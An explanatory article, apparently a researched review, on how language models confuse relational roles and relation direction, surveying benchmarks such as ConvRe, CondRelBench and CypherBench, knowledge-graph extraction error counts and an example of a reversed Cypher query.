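# How language models confuse relational roles such as payer, regulator, beneficiary and access requirement

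## Relations, roles and the ways to confuse them

A relational role is the part that a person, organisation or thing plays in a relation. In a report about a medicine, an insurer may be the payer, a public agency the regulator, and a group of patients the beneficiaries. Language models sometimes name the right entities but give them the wrong roles. They may present the regulator as the payer, or swap an access requirement with the thing it gives access to. Readers can easily miss these mistakes because every name in the answer is correct. They matter most when people use models to turn documents into databases, or to find out who covers a treatment and who qualifies for it.

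Researchers usually write a fact of this kind as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object, in that order. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, uses the same form for publishing data. In its *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), asserting a triple means claiming that the relation holds between the subject and the object. A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which entities are points and relations are arrows between them.

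The arrows matter because most relations do not survive being turned around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) sets out the standard terms. A relation R is symmetric if, whenever x bears R to y, y also bears R to x, as with "is married to". It is asymmetric if x R y rules out y R x, as with "is taller than". "Loves" is neither, since some love goes unrequited and some does not. Any two-place relation also has a converse, R⁻¹, which is the same relation read from the other end:

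y R⁻¹ x holds exactly when x R y holds.

"Pays for" and "is paid for by" are converses, as are "above" and "below". Only a symmetric relation is its own converse. If x loves y but y does not love x, then "is loved by" holds from y to x and "loves" does not. A relation and its converse still describe the same fact, so it is odd for a system to learn the fact in one direction but not the other. Trained language models can fail in this way, which researchers call the reversal curse.

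A one-word label can leave the direction of a relation unclear. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) gave models a sentence about the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage and asked for the relation from Aage to Niels. The answer in their key is "child", meaning that Aage is a child of Niels. Another version of the question defines "child" to mean that the subject has the object as a child. Under that definition the right answer would be "father", but the key still has "child". A verb phrase such as "pays for" avoids this problem.

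### An invented example

In an invented example, agency A licenses drug D, insurer I pays for it, and patients P benefit from it. Before a pharmacist may dispense D, the patient must pass test T, such as a blood test that rules out a dangerous reaction. Four triples can represent most of this.

| Triple | Role | The same fact from the other end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (A, licenses, D) | A is the regulator | (D, is licensed by, A) |
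| (I, pays for, D) | I is the payer | (D, is paid for by, I) |
| (P, benefit from, D) | P are the beneficiaries | (D, benefits, P) |
| (D, requires, T) | T is the access requirement | (T, is required for, D) |

None of the four stays true if its subject and object change places while the relation stays as it is.

### Four errors

A model that outputs (A, pays for, D) has made a relation-type error. Both entities are correct, and A is related to D, but in a different way. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports that a model made this error when it linked the city of Lyon to Rhône, the French administrative area, with the relation "country".

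The triple (T, requires, D) is a direction error: the entities and the relation are right, but the ends are swapped. It is false here but plausible, since doctors run some tests by giving a drug and measuring the response. (D, licenses, A) would be nonsense, and a program that accepts only organisations as licensers would reject it. A model can also get the direction wrong by leaving the entities in place and choosing the converse label. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* also has an example of this, with "contains" in place of "part of".

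Errors that reverse two roles can be hard to count consistently. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) compares subject, relation and object separately, with one category for matching entities with a different relation and another for a matching relation with an inconsistent pair of entities. A reversal could fall into either category, depending on how the model worded it. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving reversed roles their own category.

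Suppose a user asks who pays for D and the model answers A. This is a borrowed answer, because the model has taken A from another relation, (D, is licensed by, A), and used it to fill (D, is paid for by, ?). The relation-type error produces the same false claim, that A pays for D, but it occurs when a model extracts facts from a text and must choose the relation between two entities. To answer a question, the model has the relation and one entity and must find the other entity. *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (2025) groups swapped entities with relations that really hold with some third entity under "relation mismatch", so its count for that category cannot be used to separate direction errors from borrowed answers.

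The last error is an invented relation. A leaflet mentions I and T in the same paragraph, and the model outputs (I, administers, T), although nothing in the leaflet connects them. *GraphMERT* (2025) describes a medical case in which a model linked diabetes to mammography with the relation "has method", apparently because both words occurred in one abstract. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE English Relation Guidelines v6.2* (2008) require human annotators to mark a relation only where the sentence explicitly refers to it.

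All four errors differ from ignorance. A model that never learned who pays for D may name A because a large health body is a reasonable guess. To separate the two cases, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, generated six answers to each question. If the right answer never appeared, they attributed the error to ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they assumed the model knew the fact and asked again under a changed prompt. They set aside questions with one to five right answers.

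Depending on the model and the prompt, 4% to 24% of the answers to "known" questions were then wrong. One model placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the ordinary prompt and in the Pacific under a prompt that told it to be factual. An extra instruction to answer accurately corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but at most about 3% of those due to ignorance. The three models were small and dated from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current systems, but the method still applies. Before anyone calls the answer "A" a role confusion, they should check that the model can name I as the payer under some other wording. A model may still name D when asked what I pays for, yet fail to name I when asked who pays for D. Whether it "knows" the fact in that case depends partly on the definition of knowing.

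### Why payer and regulator are easy to mix up

The agency A and the insurer I are both organisations, and both act on the same drug. If they are swapped, the two triples still look normal. The vocabulary also overlaps, because an agency approves a drug and an insurer approves a claim for it.

Checking the type of each entity does not help much in telling roles apart. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005) describe a transfer of money with four participants: a giver, a recipient, a beneficiary and the money. Only a sum can fill the money slot, but the other three can each be a person, an organisation or a political entity such as a state, so their types do not distinguish them. Hu and colleagues similarly point out that a false medical triple can satisfy every constraint on entities, relation, types and direction,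 and that only a check against the evidence exposes it.

### Facts with more than two participants

The access requirement has a different problem: it fits poorly into a triple, because (D, requires, T) leaves out the patient. The actual rule is that a pharmacist may dispense D to a patient only if that patient has already passed T, so it relates a person, a benefit and a condition. A three-place relation can also be confused in more ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has five converses where a two-place relation has one, so its participants can be put in five wrong orders even if the relation's name stays the same.

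A model can also drop the condition altogether. If it reads the rule and outputs only (P, benefit from, D), the entities, relation and direction are all correct, but a reader will still conclude that any of these patients can have the drug. Hu and colleagues call this "conditional generalization" and warn that it may carry substantial clinical risk.

Writing more triples does not always preserve a fact with several participants. *HyperRAG* (2026), a paper on retrieving such facts, gives a small example. In one case Alice gives Bob a book and Carol a pen, and in the other she gives Bob a pen and Carol a book. If the gifts are broken into pairs that start from Alice (she gave to Bob, to Carol, a book, a pen), the two cases become identical. Adding pairs that join each recipient to a gift would distinguish them, but this doesn't work in general. Suppose Alice gives Bob a pen, Alice gives Carol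 a book, and Dan gives Bob a book. The pairs then include Alice with Bob, Alice with a book, and Bob with a book, which are all the pairs one would expect if Alice had given Bob a book, although she didn't.

The usual solution is to treat the event as an entity and attach each participant to it by a named role. W3C's *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web* (2006) gives the example of John buying a book from an online shop for $15 as a birthday gift. The purchase gets its own node, with links to the buyer, the seller, the object, the purpose and the amount. Each link is still an ordinary triple, but the shared node connects all the participants to the same purchase.

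In the invented case, a dispensing event could have slots for the drug (D), the patient (one of P), the payer (I) and the condition (this patient has passed T). The giver, recipient and beneficiary roles from the money-transfer scheme also make the payment clearer. I is the giver, the pharmacy is the recipient, and the patient is the beneficiary but doesn't handle any money. The triple (I, pays for, D) omits the pharmacy and the patient.

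Roles of this kind also stay the same when the grammar changes. The English Constructicon's *Giving "V n n" construction* has the example "We had to pay Aberdeen a fairly hefty ground rent", with "we" as the donor and Aberdeen as the recipient. In "Aberdeen got a hefty ground rent from us", Aberdeen is the subject but still the recipient. A model can still put the wrong participant in the payer slot when the roles are named, but the error is easier to find because every participant is listed with its role.

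### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. It is trained to predict the next token from the text so far. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the actual next token more likely. The sentence "I pays for D" therefore trains the model to produce D after "I pays for".

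The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately, and researchers think they hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Both add their results to the vector, so by the later layers the vector at the token "D" can carry information about who licenses the drug and who pays for it.

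Carrying the names is not enough, though. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum of vectors has no order: a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would get the same representation. In the same way, if a vector were just the sum of "A", "I", "payer" and "regulator", it would be identical whichever of the two bodies paid. One way out is to multiply each entity's vector by a matrix that belongs to its role before adding:

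r = Mx + Ny

In the sum Mx + Ny, x is the payer's vector, y is the regulator's, and M and N are two different fixed matrices. Swapping the entities gives My + Nx, which is generally a different vector, and under fairly mild assumptions a later layer can recover x and y separately. Attention layers do something similar, since each head applies its own matrix to what it copies. Wattenberg and Viégas stress that the match is inexact and leave open which mechanisms real networks use.

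A model can draw on knowledge in the weights, which it learned in training, or knowledge in the prompt, which the user supplies as text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) makes a similar distinction between hallucinations (made-up or mistaken output) that are false about the world and those that are unfaithful to a reference text. If a user pastes in the coverage policy for D and the model wrongly names A as the payer, it has misread the policy, and anyone can check the answer against the text. If the policy isn't in the prompt, the model has failed to recall the payer, and the first question is whether it knows the payer at all.

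With real names, a model can answer a reading question from memory without using the text, which makes it hard to distinguish reading from recall. Efeoglu and Paschke therefore also ran their questions with the names replaced by "XXX" and "YYY".

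## Tests in which the relation is stated in the prompt

A reading test puts everything the model needs into the prompt. What the model learned in training can still interfere, because its training data included most relations and many of the names.

### Redefined relations

*An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConvRe, a benchmark of 17 relations and 1,240 triples from public knowledge graphs. Each prompt defines a relation either in the usual way or as its converse, and the model has to apply that definition even when it conflicts with the relation's usual meaning.

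One item reverses the relation "has part". Normally (sword, has part, hilt) means that a sword has a hilt, but the prompt defines (x, has part, y) to mean that y has a part called x. It then presents the triple (?, has part, hilt), and the model must choose between "Find an entity that has a part called hilt" and "Find an entity that hilt contains". The second is correct because, under the prompt's definition, the missing entity is a part of the hilt. A model that goes by the ordinary meaning of "has part" will choose the first.

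The wrong option also repeats the phrase "has a part called" from the definition, so a model that only matches words will tend to choose it. Qi and colleagues reworded the options to measure this effect. GPT-4 answered 16% of such items correctly when the wrong option repeated the phrase and 23% when it used "possesses a specific component named" instead, compared with 50% for guessing.

Items like this one, which go from a triple to a sentence, make up a task called Re2Text. In the other task, Text2Re, the model gets a sentence and picks the matching triple. Every relation had to make sense in both directions so that a model could not answer from common sense. Readers know from common sense, for example, who did the kicking in "the ball was kicked by the boy" without attending to the grammar (*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, 2025).

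The table gives accuracy on Text2Re for GPT-4 and for Google's Flan-T5 models, which run from Small to XXL.

| Model | Usual definition | Converse definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 Small | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Flan-T5 Base | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| Flan-T5 Large | 77.3% | 21.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 90.6% | 17.8% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 97.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 93.6% | 17.1% |

Larger models did worse on converse definitions, and Qi and colleagues found the same rough trend, with exceptions, in other model families. The small models scored about 50% on everything, which is what guessing gives, so their higher scores on converse definitions don't show better understanding. The two scores for Flan-T5 XXL add up to nearly 100%, as they would if the model ignored the definition and gave the same answer either way.

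ConvRe may test whether a model will override a word's usual meaning when told to, rather than whether it understands relations. Few real documents redefine "has part" to mean "is part of", and a model that does not follow such an instruction might still read ordinary text well. To check this, Qi and colleagues took a subset of 328 triples and replaced each relation's name with "relation R", which has no usual meaning. GPT-4's accuracy on converse definitions in Re2Text rose to 56% with the easier wording and 44% with the harder one, so the familiar names had evidently been lowering its accuracy to below chance.

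Even after removing them, GPT-4 still did not interpret converse definitions reliably. With the same neutral name, it scored 98.5% when the definition kept x before y, as in "x has a part called y", but fell to about chance when the definition put y first. It may have treated the first item in the triple as the subject of the sentence. This is a failure to follow a stated relation, though a rather artificial one.

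The result for "hypernym" also suggests that models tend to fall back on familiar meanings. A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "animal" is for "dog". GPT-4 got 71% of these items right in the harder version of Re2Text, compared with an average of 16% over all relations. The label doesn't make clear which entity is broader, so the model probably has less of a usual meaning to override.

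GPT-4 did much better on the harder Re2Text items when it was prompted to work through the problem in steps. With three solved examples alone, it scored 23%. When the examples also spelled out the reasoning and the prompt warned it to watch the order of the entities, it scored 93%. With the same help, it scored only 53% on Text2Re. The models tested all date from 2023 or earlier, and many current models reason before answering without being told to, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest.

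### Direction in ordinary sentences

A more natural test is whether a model can tell the direction of a relation in an ordinary sentence. *Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?* (Lyu, Wu et al., 2021) uses sentences such as "Jack is the father of Jackson", with one name marked as entity 1 and the other as entity 2. The correct label is "Father-Child(e1,e2)" if Jack is entity 1, but "Father-Child(e2,e1)" if the marks are swapped and the sentence is left unchanged.

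The tested classifiers were built on BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to predict masked words. Their scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the labels. The simplest classifier scored 81 on the ordinary test and 8 after the swap. It gave the same label again to 79% of the items it had first classified correctly, so it had detected a father and a child without distinguishing one from the other.

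Better designs and larger versions of BERT scored 40 to 62 after the swap. All of them had scored between 86 and 90 on the ordinary test, so that test barely showed how much they differed in handling the direction of a relation.

Efeoglu and Paschke tested instruction-following models on their benchmark of 5,457 sentences and 27 inverse relation labels, taken from the FewRel and TekGen datasets. For each sentence, the model chose between the relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation. They asked about both directions, for example from Aage Bohr to Niels Bohr ("head to tail") and from Niels to Aage ("tail to head"). The five models were small and open, with at most about eight billion weights each.

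On FewRel with real names, the mean score was 35.0 from head to tail and 54.1 from tail to head, a statistically significant difference. On TekGen, the means were 56.4 and 54.6, which did not differ significantly.

On TekGen, the scores for the two directions differed by an average of 43 points for a given model and relation pair, more than the 30 points on FewRel. Neither direction consistently scored higher, so the differences cancelled out, and the null result does not show that direction made no difference. The result is also harder to interpret because the comparison counted all 16 of TekGen's relation pairs, including 4 that had no sentences of their own.

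Some scores are so low that they need another explanation. Without descriptions of the relations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9 on FewRel in one direction and 2.7 in the other, and Mistral-7B scored about 2 in both. A model guessing among three options would be right about a third of the time.

The answer key may be partly responsible. In the Bohr example, it contradicts the description of "child" in the prompt and the description of "father" as the "male parent of the subject". A model that followed both descriptions would answer "father" for Aage to Niels and "child" for Niels to Aage, and both answers would be wrong according to the key. If all the sentences labelled "child" use the same convention, it affects 988 items.

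But the answer key cannot explain everything. Adding the descriptions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.9 to 24.9 in one direction and from 2.7 to 69.6 in the other, whereas descriptions that contradicted the key throughout should have lowered it. The answer format may also explain some of the low scores. A model that has to choose A, B or C may reply with a letter, a word or a sentence, and any mismatch with the scoring program would produce scores near zero regardless of what the model understood.

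The scores also depend on how they are averaged. The models' overall head-to-tail scores on TekGen average about 25, but the mean is 56 when each relation pair is scored separately. Macro-F1 over many labels can be much lower than the share of correct answers, so comparing these figures with chance is risky.

Replacing the names with invented ones or with the masks "XXX" and "YYY" lowered the mean on FewRel by about three to five points and had no significant effect on TekGen. Individual models' scores changed more. With descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70 to 14 in one direction when the names were invented, but only to 53 when they were masked. If its score had depended on learned facts about the real people, masking should have lowered it at least as much. Efeoglu and Paschke warn that their software left some names unchanged, and that a new name may not suit a relation such as "father".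 The study is good evidence that small models are sensitive to direction and wording, but not a reliable estimate of how often they reverse a relation.

### Guessing from types and remembered facts

Older extraction systems show more clearly how a model can score well without reading the relation. If one entity is a capital city and the other a country, "capital of" is a good guess regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Entity or Relation Embeddings?*, Mtumbuka and Schockaert (2023) tested how well such guesses work on TACRED, a benchmark of news and web text. They gave a classifier vectors from a separate model that had learned mainly each entity's type, and nothing about relations as such. The classifier reached an F1 of 69.8, compared with 61.4 in the same experiments for the usual design, which joins the vectors of the two entities after training them on relations.

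Entity types can't distinguish two relations that join the same types of entity. About 70% of the usual design's errors involved the label "no relation", either given wrongly or missed. In most of the others, the model confused relations that join the same types, such as founders with top employees, or siblings with children. For example, it labelled Angelo Mozilo a top member or employee of Countrywide Financial when the sentence called him a co-founder. A model could confuse payers and regulators in the same way.

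An alternative design added a phrase such as "The relation between Paris and France is ..." and predicted the relation from a hidden word in it. This design handled entity types poorly and sometimes reversed the direction, giving "parents" when the correct answer was "children". Combining the two designs raised F1 to 78.5, because each supplied information the other lacked.

Models can also extract a relation they remember from training instead of the one stated in the prompt. In *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021) took the sentence "John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln, was an actor" and swapped the two names. The models had seen the true triple, (Booth, Kill, Lincoln), in training, but the new sentence states the reverse. The table gives F1 scores for sentences about killing. The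 last column scores how often a model extracted the reverse of the relation stated in the swapped sentence.

| Model | Original sentences | Swapped sentences | Reverse of the swapped sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |

SpERT and TABTO produced the original fact more often than the swapped one stated in the sentence. PURE did much better. It first finds the entities and their types, then classifies the relation with a separately trained model, and Taillé and colleagues think this makes it less dependent on the particular words. Sentences about places located in other places gave similar but weaker results, which are harder to interpret because the swap often puts a country inside a city. It is also unclear how much of the memorization came from the extraction training and how much from BERT's earlier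 training on general text.

All of these systems are far smaller than current language models, so their error rates do not carry over. The test would still be worth running on current models, especially with documents that contradict well-known facts. If a new policy moves a drug from one insurer to another, a model that extracts the old insurer has made the Booth mistake. A test on familiar, unchanged policies would never detect this.

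### When no label fits

A model can also decline to name a relation. Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, studied this with GPT-4 and two smaller open models, on financial filings and on TACRED. In one example, a model's reasoning identified one entity as owning or holding shares in the other, but the model answered "no relation" because the list of allowed labels had no such relation. They call this conservative bias.

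The paper's summary has conservative bias occurring twice as often as hallucination, by which it means naming a relation outside the list. The two rates have different denominators, however:

conservative bias rate = (cases where the reasoning names a better relation) / (cases where the model settles for "no relation")

hallucination rate = (relations from outside the list) / (all cases)

The comparison between conservative bias and hallucination changes when both are measured as shares of all cases. On the financial filings, at the lower of two randomness settings, GPT-4 chose "no relation" in 57.7% of cases and named a better relation in 1.14% of those. Conservative bias therefore occurred in about 0.7% of all cases, compared with 0.04% for hallucination. On TACRED, the same calculation gives about 0.1% for conservative bias and 15.5% for hallucination, so which fault is more common depends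 heavily on the data.

Aguda and colleagues analysed only items that human annotators had marked "no relation". Because that cautious answer is correct by the annotators' standard, the study does not measure how often a model misses a relation that is on the list. It is more informative about the effect of the list itself. When GPT-4 was free to name any relation, it proposed one for 77% to 82% of these items. Some of those will be real relations missing from the list, and others will be invented. If a list lacks "pays for", a cautious model will answer "no relation" and leave the payer out, while a less cautious one may force the payer into some other role.

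### Following several relations at once

Newer models have done better on relations in plain English, at least in a small artificial world. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) described six people to a model and listed who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child. They gave a worked example and then asked questions such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" To answer, a model has to find Amber's parent and then that person's friend, without mistaking an enemy for a friend or a child for a parent.

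A harder version replaced the names of people and relations with arbitrary letters, so that a model couldn't rely on familiar words. For example, Amber became h and "friend" became x. The table gives the share of people identified correctly, averaged over two ways of phrasing the question. Each model's score is based on 80 questions. The human participants were 32 online volunteers, who saw only questions with two relations.

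| | Two relations, English | Two relations, letters | Five relations, English | Five relations, letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 84.4% | 81.3% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 73.8% |
| o3-mini | 93.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 98.8% | 85.0% | 93.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.8% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.3% | 87.5% | 88.8% | 25.0% |

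In English, GPT-4.1 almost never made a mistake, even with five relations in a row. The letters made a large difference to every model on the longer questions, and Qwen2.5-32B scored close to the 17% expected from guessing among six people. The distilled DeepSeek model, which is the same Qwen model with extra training in reasoning, scored 77.5%. As with GPT-4 on ConvRe, much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of several steps.

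Evelo and colleagues also asked for each phrase's structure as a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)). The models got 95.0% of the formulas right but named the right person only 79.8% of the time. Human volunteers got 71.1% of the formulas right and named the right person 82.8% of the time. A model can therefore work out which relation applies to whom and still name the wrong person when it has to find the answer in the list.

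The test provides less evidence about whether models confuse the direction of a relation, because the prompt gives the full set of relations. A model can look up each step without having to infer "child" from "parent". The scores also don't distinguish between a model that took the wrong relation and one that lost its place in the chain. The comparison with people is narrow. Each volunteer answered eight questions from written instructions under time pressure, after Evelo and colleagues had excluded eight other volunteers who failed simple control questions.

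### Losing the condition

Of the reading tests, the benchmark in *CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing access requirements. Each fact has the form (E1, R, E2 | C), where C is the condition under which relation R holds between entities E1 and E2. One example comes from a medical paper, which found that having two or more births lowered breast cancer risk only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. A model that omits the mutation wrongly applies the finding to all women.

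They built the benchmark from synthetic paragraphs, medical papers and Reddit posts. For each fact, they wrote five claims and asked models whether the text supported them. For the invented drug D and its required test T, the claims might look like this:

| Change | Claim | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Patients who have passed T may receive D | Supported |
| Condition removed | Patients may receive D | Not enough evidence |
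| Condition replaced | Patients over 65 may receive D | Not enough evidence |
| Condition contradicted | Patients who have failed T may receive D | Not supported |
| Relation contradicted | Patients who have passed T may not receive D | Not supported |

Anuyah and colleagues define the overgeneralization rate as the share of claims with a removed, replaced or contradicted condition that a model labels "supported". A stricter score counts a fact as correct only if the model gets all five claims right. Models often accepted the original claim but answered incorrectly when the condition was missing or different. Models trained to follow instructions often overgeneralized more than smaller models trained on text from the relevant field.

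One objection is that "Patients may receive D" could mean that some patients may receive it, which would make "supported" a reasonable answer. This ambiguity matters less when the condition is replaced and hardly at all when it is contradicted, so the three cases are best considered separately.

A second experiment avoids the problem by asking models to extract the relation and its condition from the text. On the medical papers, GPT-5.4-mini recovered both entities and the relation for 34% of the facts, but missed the condition in 27% of those cases. Among the facts whose entities and relation they recovered, Kimi-K2 missed the condition in 31% and Llama-3.3-70B in 19%. On the synthetic paragraphs, all three models missed it in only about 5% of such cases. Tests on text written from templates may therefore badly understate how often models miss conditions. The Reddit results were much worse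 overall, but human annotators also often disagreed about the full facts in that data.

These are the most recent reading results described here, but none of them covers a leading model of late 2026. GPT-4.1 already made almost no errors with relations in plain English, and in *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read who did what to whom almost perfectly from the internal vectors of three open models. A short paragraph that says who pays for a drug and who licenses it should therefore rarely confuse a current model. The results give more reason to check a model's work when the text attaches a condition, uses a label in an unfamiliar sense or requires several steps.

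## Errors counted in knowledge graphs, database queries and policy documents

A test item usually covers one relation or a short chain of them. A working system may extract dozens of relations from web pages, store them in a graph, and later search the graph or the original text to answer a question. The system can confuse roles at each step, so a low error rate at one step doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

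### Extracting triples from text

The lowest error rate comes from a research agent, a system that searches the web over several rounds and then writes a report. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, built one that runs on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 and stores its findings in a knowledge graph. Each edge includes the identifiers of its evidence, so a triple (an edge and the two nodes it connects) can be compared with its source. They analysed all 6,014 triples that the agent extracted in its first round on 100 research questions, and classed 2.4% as faulty.

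| Fault | Share of all triples | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence suggests the relation but does not state it | 1.48% | 89 |
| The evidence gives no basis for the triple | 0.65% | 39 |
| The direction or meaning is subtly distorted | 0.27% | 16 |

The last category combines direction errors with other distortions of meaning, so it doesn't give a separate rate for either. Some relation-type errors may also be in the first category. If a page describes an agency's decision to license a drug and the agent records that the agency funds the drug, a checker could reasonably put the error in either category.

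One of the 16 triples stated that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people. After another round of searching, the agent changed the relation to "results from". Shi and colleagues treat the first version as reversing cause and effect. But each could influence the other, so whether the first triple was an error depends on what its source stated.

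The agent revises its graph after every round, and only seven faulty triples had prompted a search before it corrected them. Shi and colleagues do not count how many faulty triples remained in the finished graph. They checked their own system and do not say whether people or a model judged the triples. They also checked only the relations the agent extracted, so the count excludes any it missed, although a missing payer can be as harmful as a wrong one.

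Missed relations make up a large part of the errors in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026). Zhang and Zhang annotated 305 abstracts and 74 full papers about language processing, using nine relations such as "used for", "part of" and "superclass of". For each pair of entities, a model had to choose one of the nine or answer "irrelevant", which was correct for about 90% of the pairs. They compared models of under a billion weights to models of three to eight billion, all trained on the same task.

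The table gives errors on the full papers for five of the models. The first two are small.

| Model | Relation given to an unrelated pair | Relation missed | Wrong relation chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-SciBERT | 160.6 | 213.4 | 13.0 |
| R-BERT | 137.8 | 242.8 | 11.0 |
| T5 | 281.8 | 113.6 | 8.6 |
| Llama 2 | 119.8 | 228.2 | 5.4 |
| ChatGLM3 | 236.2 | 219.6 | 26.6 |

Across both sets of texts, choosing the wrong relation for a related pair accounted for only about 1% to 6% of each model's errors. This suggests that relation-type errors are rare, at least with these nine labels. Direction errors may still be common, because most of them probably fall into the other two columns. "Superclass of" has no converse on the list, so a model that reverses it misses the relation when the entities come in the right order and invents one when they come in the wrong order. This adds one error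 to each of the first two columns and none to the third.

Zhang and Zhang therefore examined direction separately, using test items with reversed pairs from relations such as "superclass of" and "part of". The larger models generally made fewer direction errors than RE-SciBERT, the best small model. T5 and Llama 2 both made fewer on abstracts, and the chat version of Llama 2 made the fewest on full papers.

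Scores on two of the labels also suggest that direction adds difficulty. "Compare" applies when a text compares two methods, and "directed-compare" when it also indicates which one did better. On the full papers, RE-SciBERT had an F1 of 87.7 for "compare" and 54.6 for "directed-compare", while T5 had 77.2 and 56.9. In one sentence, the method Struct-LP improves on a baseline, but "not as well as" another method, G-Re-Rank. RE-SciBERT found no relation between the two named methods, whereas T5 found the directed comparison. The evidence is limited because the full papers contain only 142 examples of "compare" and 122 of "directed-compare", and the two kinds of sentence may differ in other ways.

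GPT-5 mini, which had no training on the task, reached a macro-F1 of 23.8 on the abstracts, compared with 74.1 for T5. Its main problem was low precision, since it found relations in many pairs that the annotators considered irrelevant. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that it confused roles more often. The score measures how well a model follows one annotation scheme, which gives a large advantage to a model that has seen thousands of examples of that scheme.

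Some apparent model errors were annotators' mistakes. Zhang and Zhang rechecked the pairs on which a model had disagreed with the original label and found the label wrong in 14% of the cases from abstracts and 18% of those from full papers. They had no comparable check for pairs on which the model and the annotator had made the same mistake.

Models have more trouble with stories. In *Symbolic Thought*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models extract the relationships between characters in 19 narratives, choosing from 160 relationship types. GPT-4.1 did best of three models, with an F1 of only 33.4. They report that models often struggled with the direction of a relationship, and that neither worked examples nor extra instructions helped much. They give no count of direction errors, so the low F1 doesn't show how common those errors were.

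Simple logic can expose a reversed relation. One extracted graph listed a character called Scott as both the child and the father of Andrew Palowski. A rule that nobody can be both to the same person flags the conflict but doesn't identify the false triple. When Zhao and colleagues asked a model to decide, it often got both relations wrong. They then retrieved the relevant passages and made the model choose from fixed options. With this step and other logical rules, GPT-4.1's F1 rose to 37.9. The rule doesn't help if a model extracts only the reversed triple, because no other triple contradicts it.

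Some apparent relation-type errors are differences of interpretation. In one story, a man confides in a priest, who comforts him and persuades him to enter a treatment programme. Human annotators called the priest a helper, while models described him as someone who received information from the man. Zhao and colleagues accept that the models' description isn't entirely wrong, only more superficial. An insurer that pays for a drug and also decides which patients qualify would raise the same difficulty, since "payer" would be correct but might not answer the question.

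### Querying a graph

Once the facts are in a graph, a system has to translate each question into a query. In Cypher, a common query language for graph databases, an arrow shows the direction of each relation. *CypherBench* (Feng, Papicchio and Rahman, 2024) tested whether models could write Cypher queries from a question and the graph's schema, which lists the permitted types of entity and relation. GPT-4o got 60% of the questions right and Llama 3.1 8B got 19%. Feng and colleagues annotated the errors in 50 failures from each model by hand, and reversing the direction of a relation was among the frequent errors in both samples.

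One question asked for the Coca-Cola subsidiary that was launched most recently. With the variable names shortened, the faulty query was:

```
MATCH (c:Company {name: 'The Coca-Cola Company'})
      -[:subsidiaryOf]->(s:Company)
RETURN s.name ORDER BY s.launch_year DESC LIMIT 1
```

In the schema, "subsidiaryOf" runs from the subsidiary to its parent. The query therefore looks for companies that own Coca-Cola. To correct it, one only has to turn the arrow round:

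```
MATCH (c:Company {name: 'The Coca-Cola Company'})
      <-[:subsidiaryOf]-(s:Company)
```

Both versions are valid queries because the relation links one company to another. If Coca-Cola has no parent in the graph, the faulty query returns nothing, and the user may notice that something is wrong. For a company with both a parent and subsidiaries, it would return the parent's name as if it were the newest subsidiary. When a relation links two different types of entity, a reversed query usually returns nothing. For example, reversing "flowsThrough" would search for countries that flow through rivers.

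Models made the same mistake when wording questions for the benchmark. Feng and colleagues generated stilted questions from templates and asked a model to make them sound natural. Although the prompt included the correct query and explained what its arrows meant, a common error was to confuse companies that are subsidiaries with companies that have them. They added three rounds of automatic checking and revision, then inspected every test question themselves.

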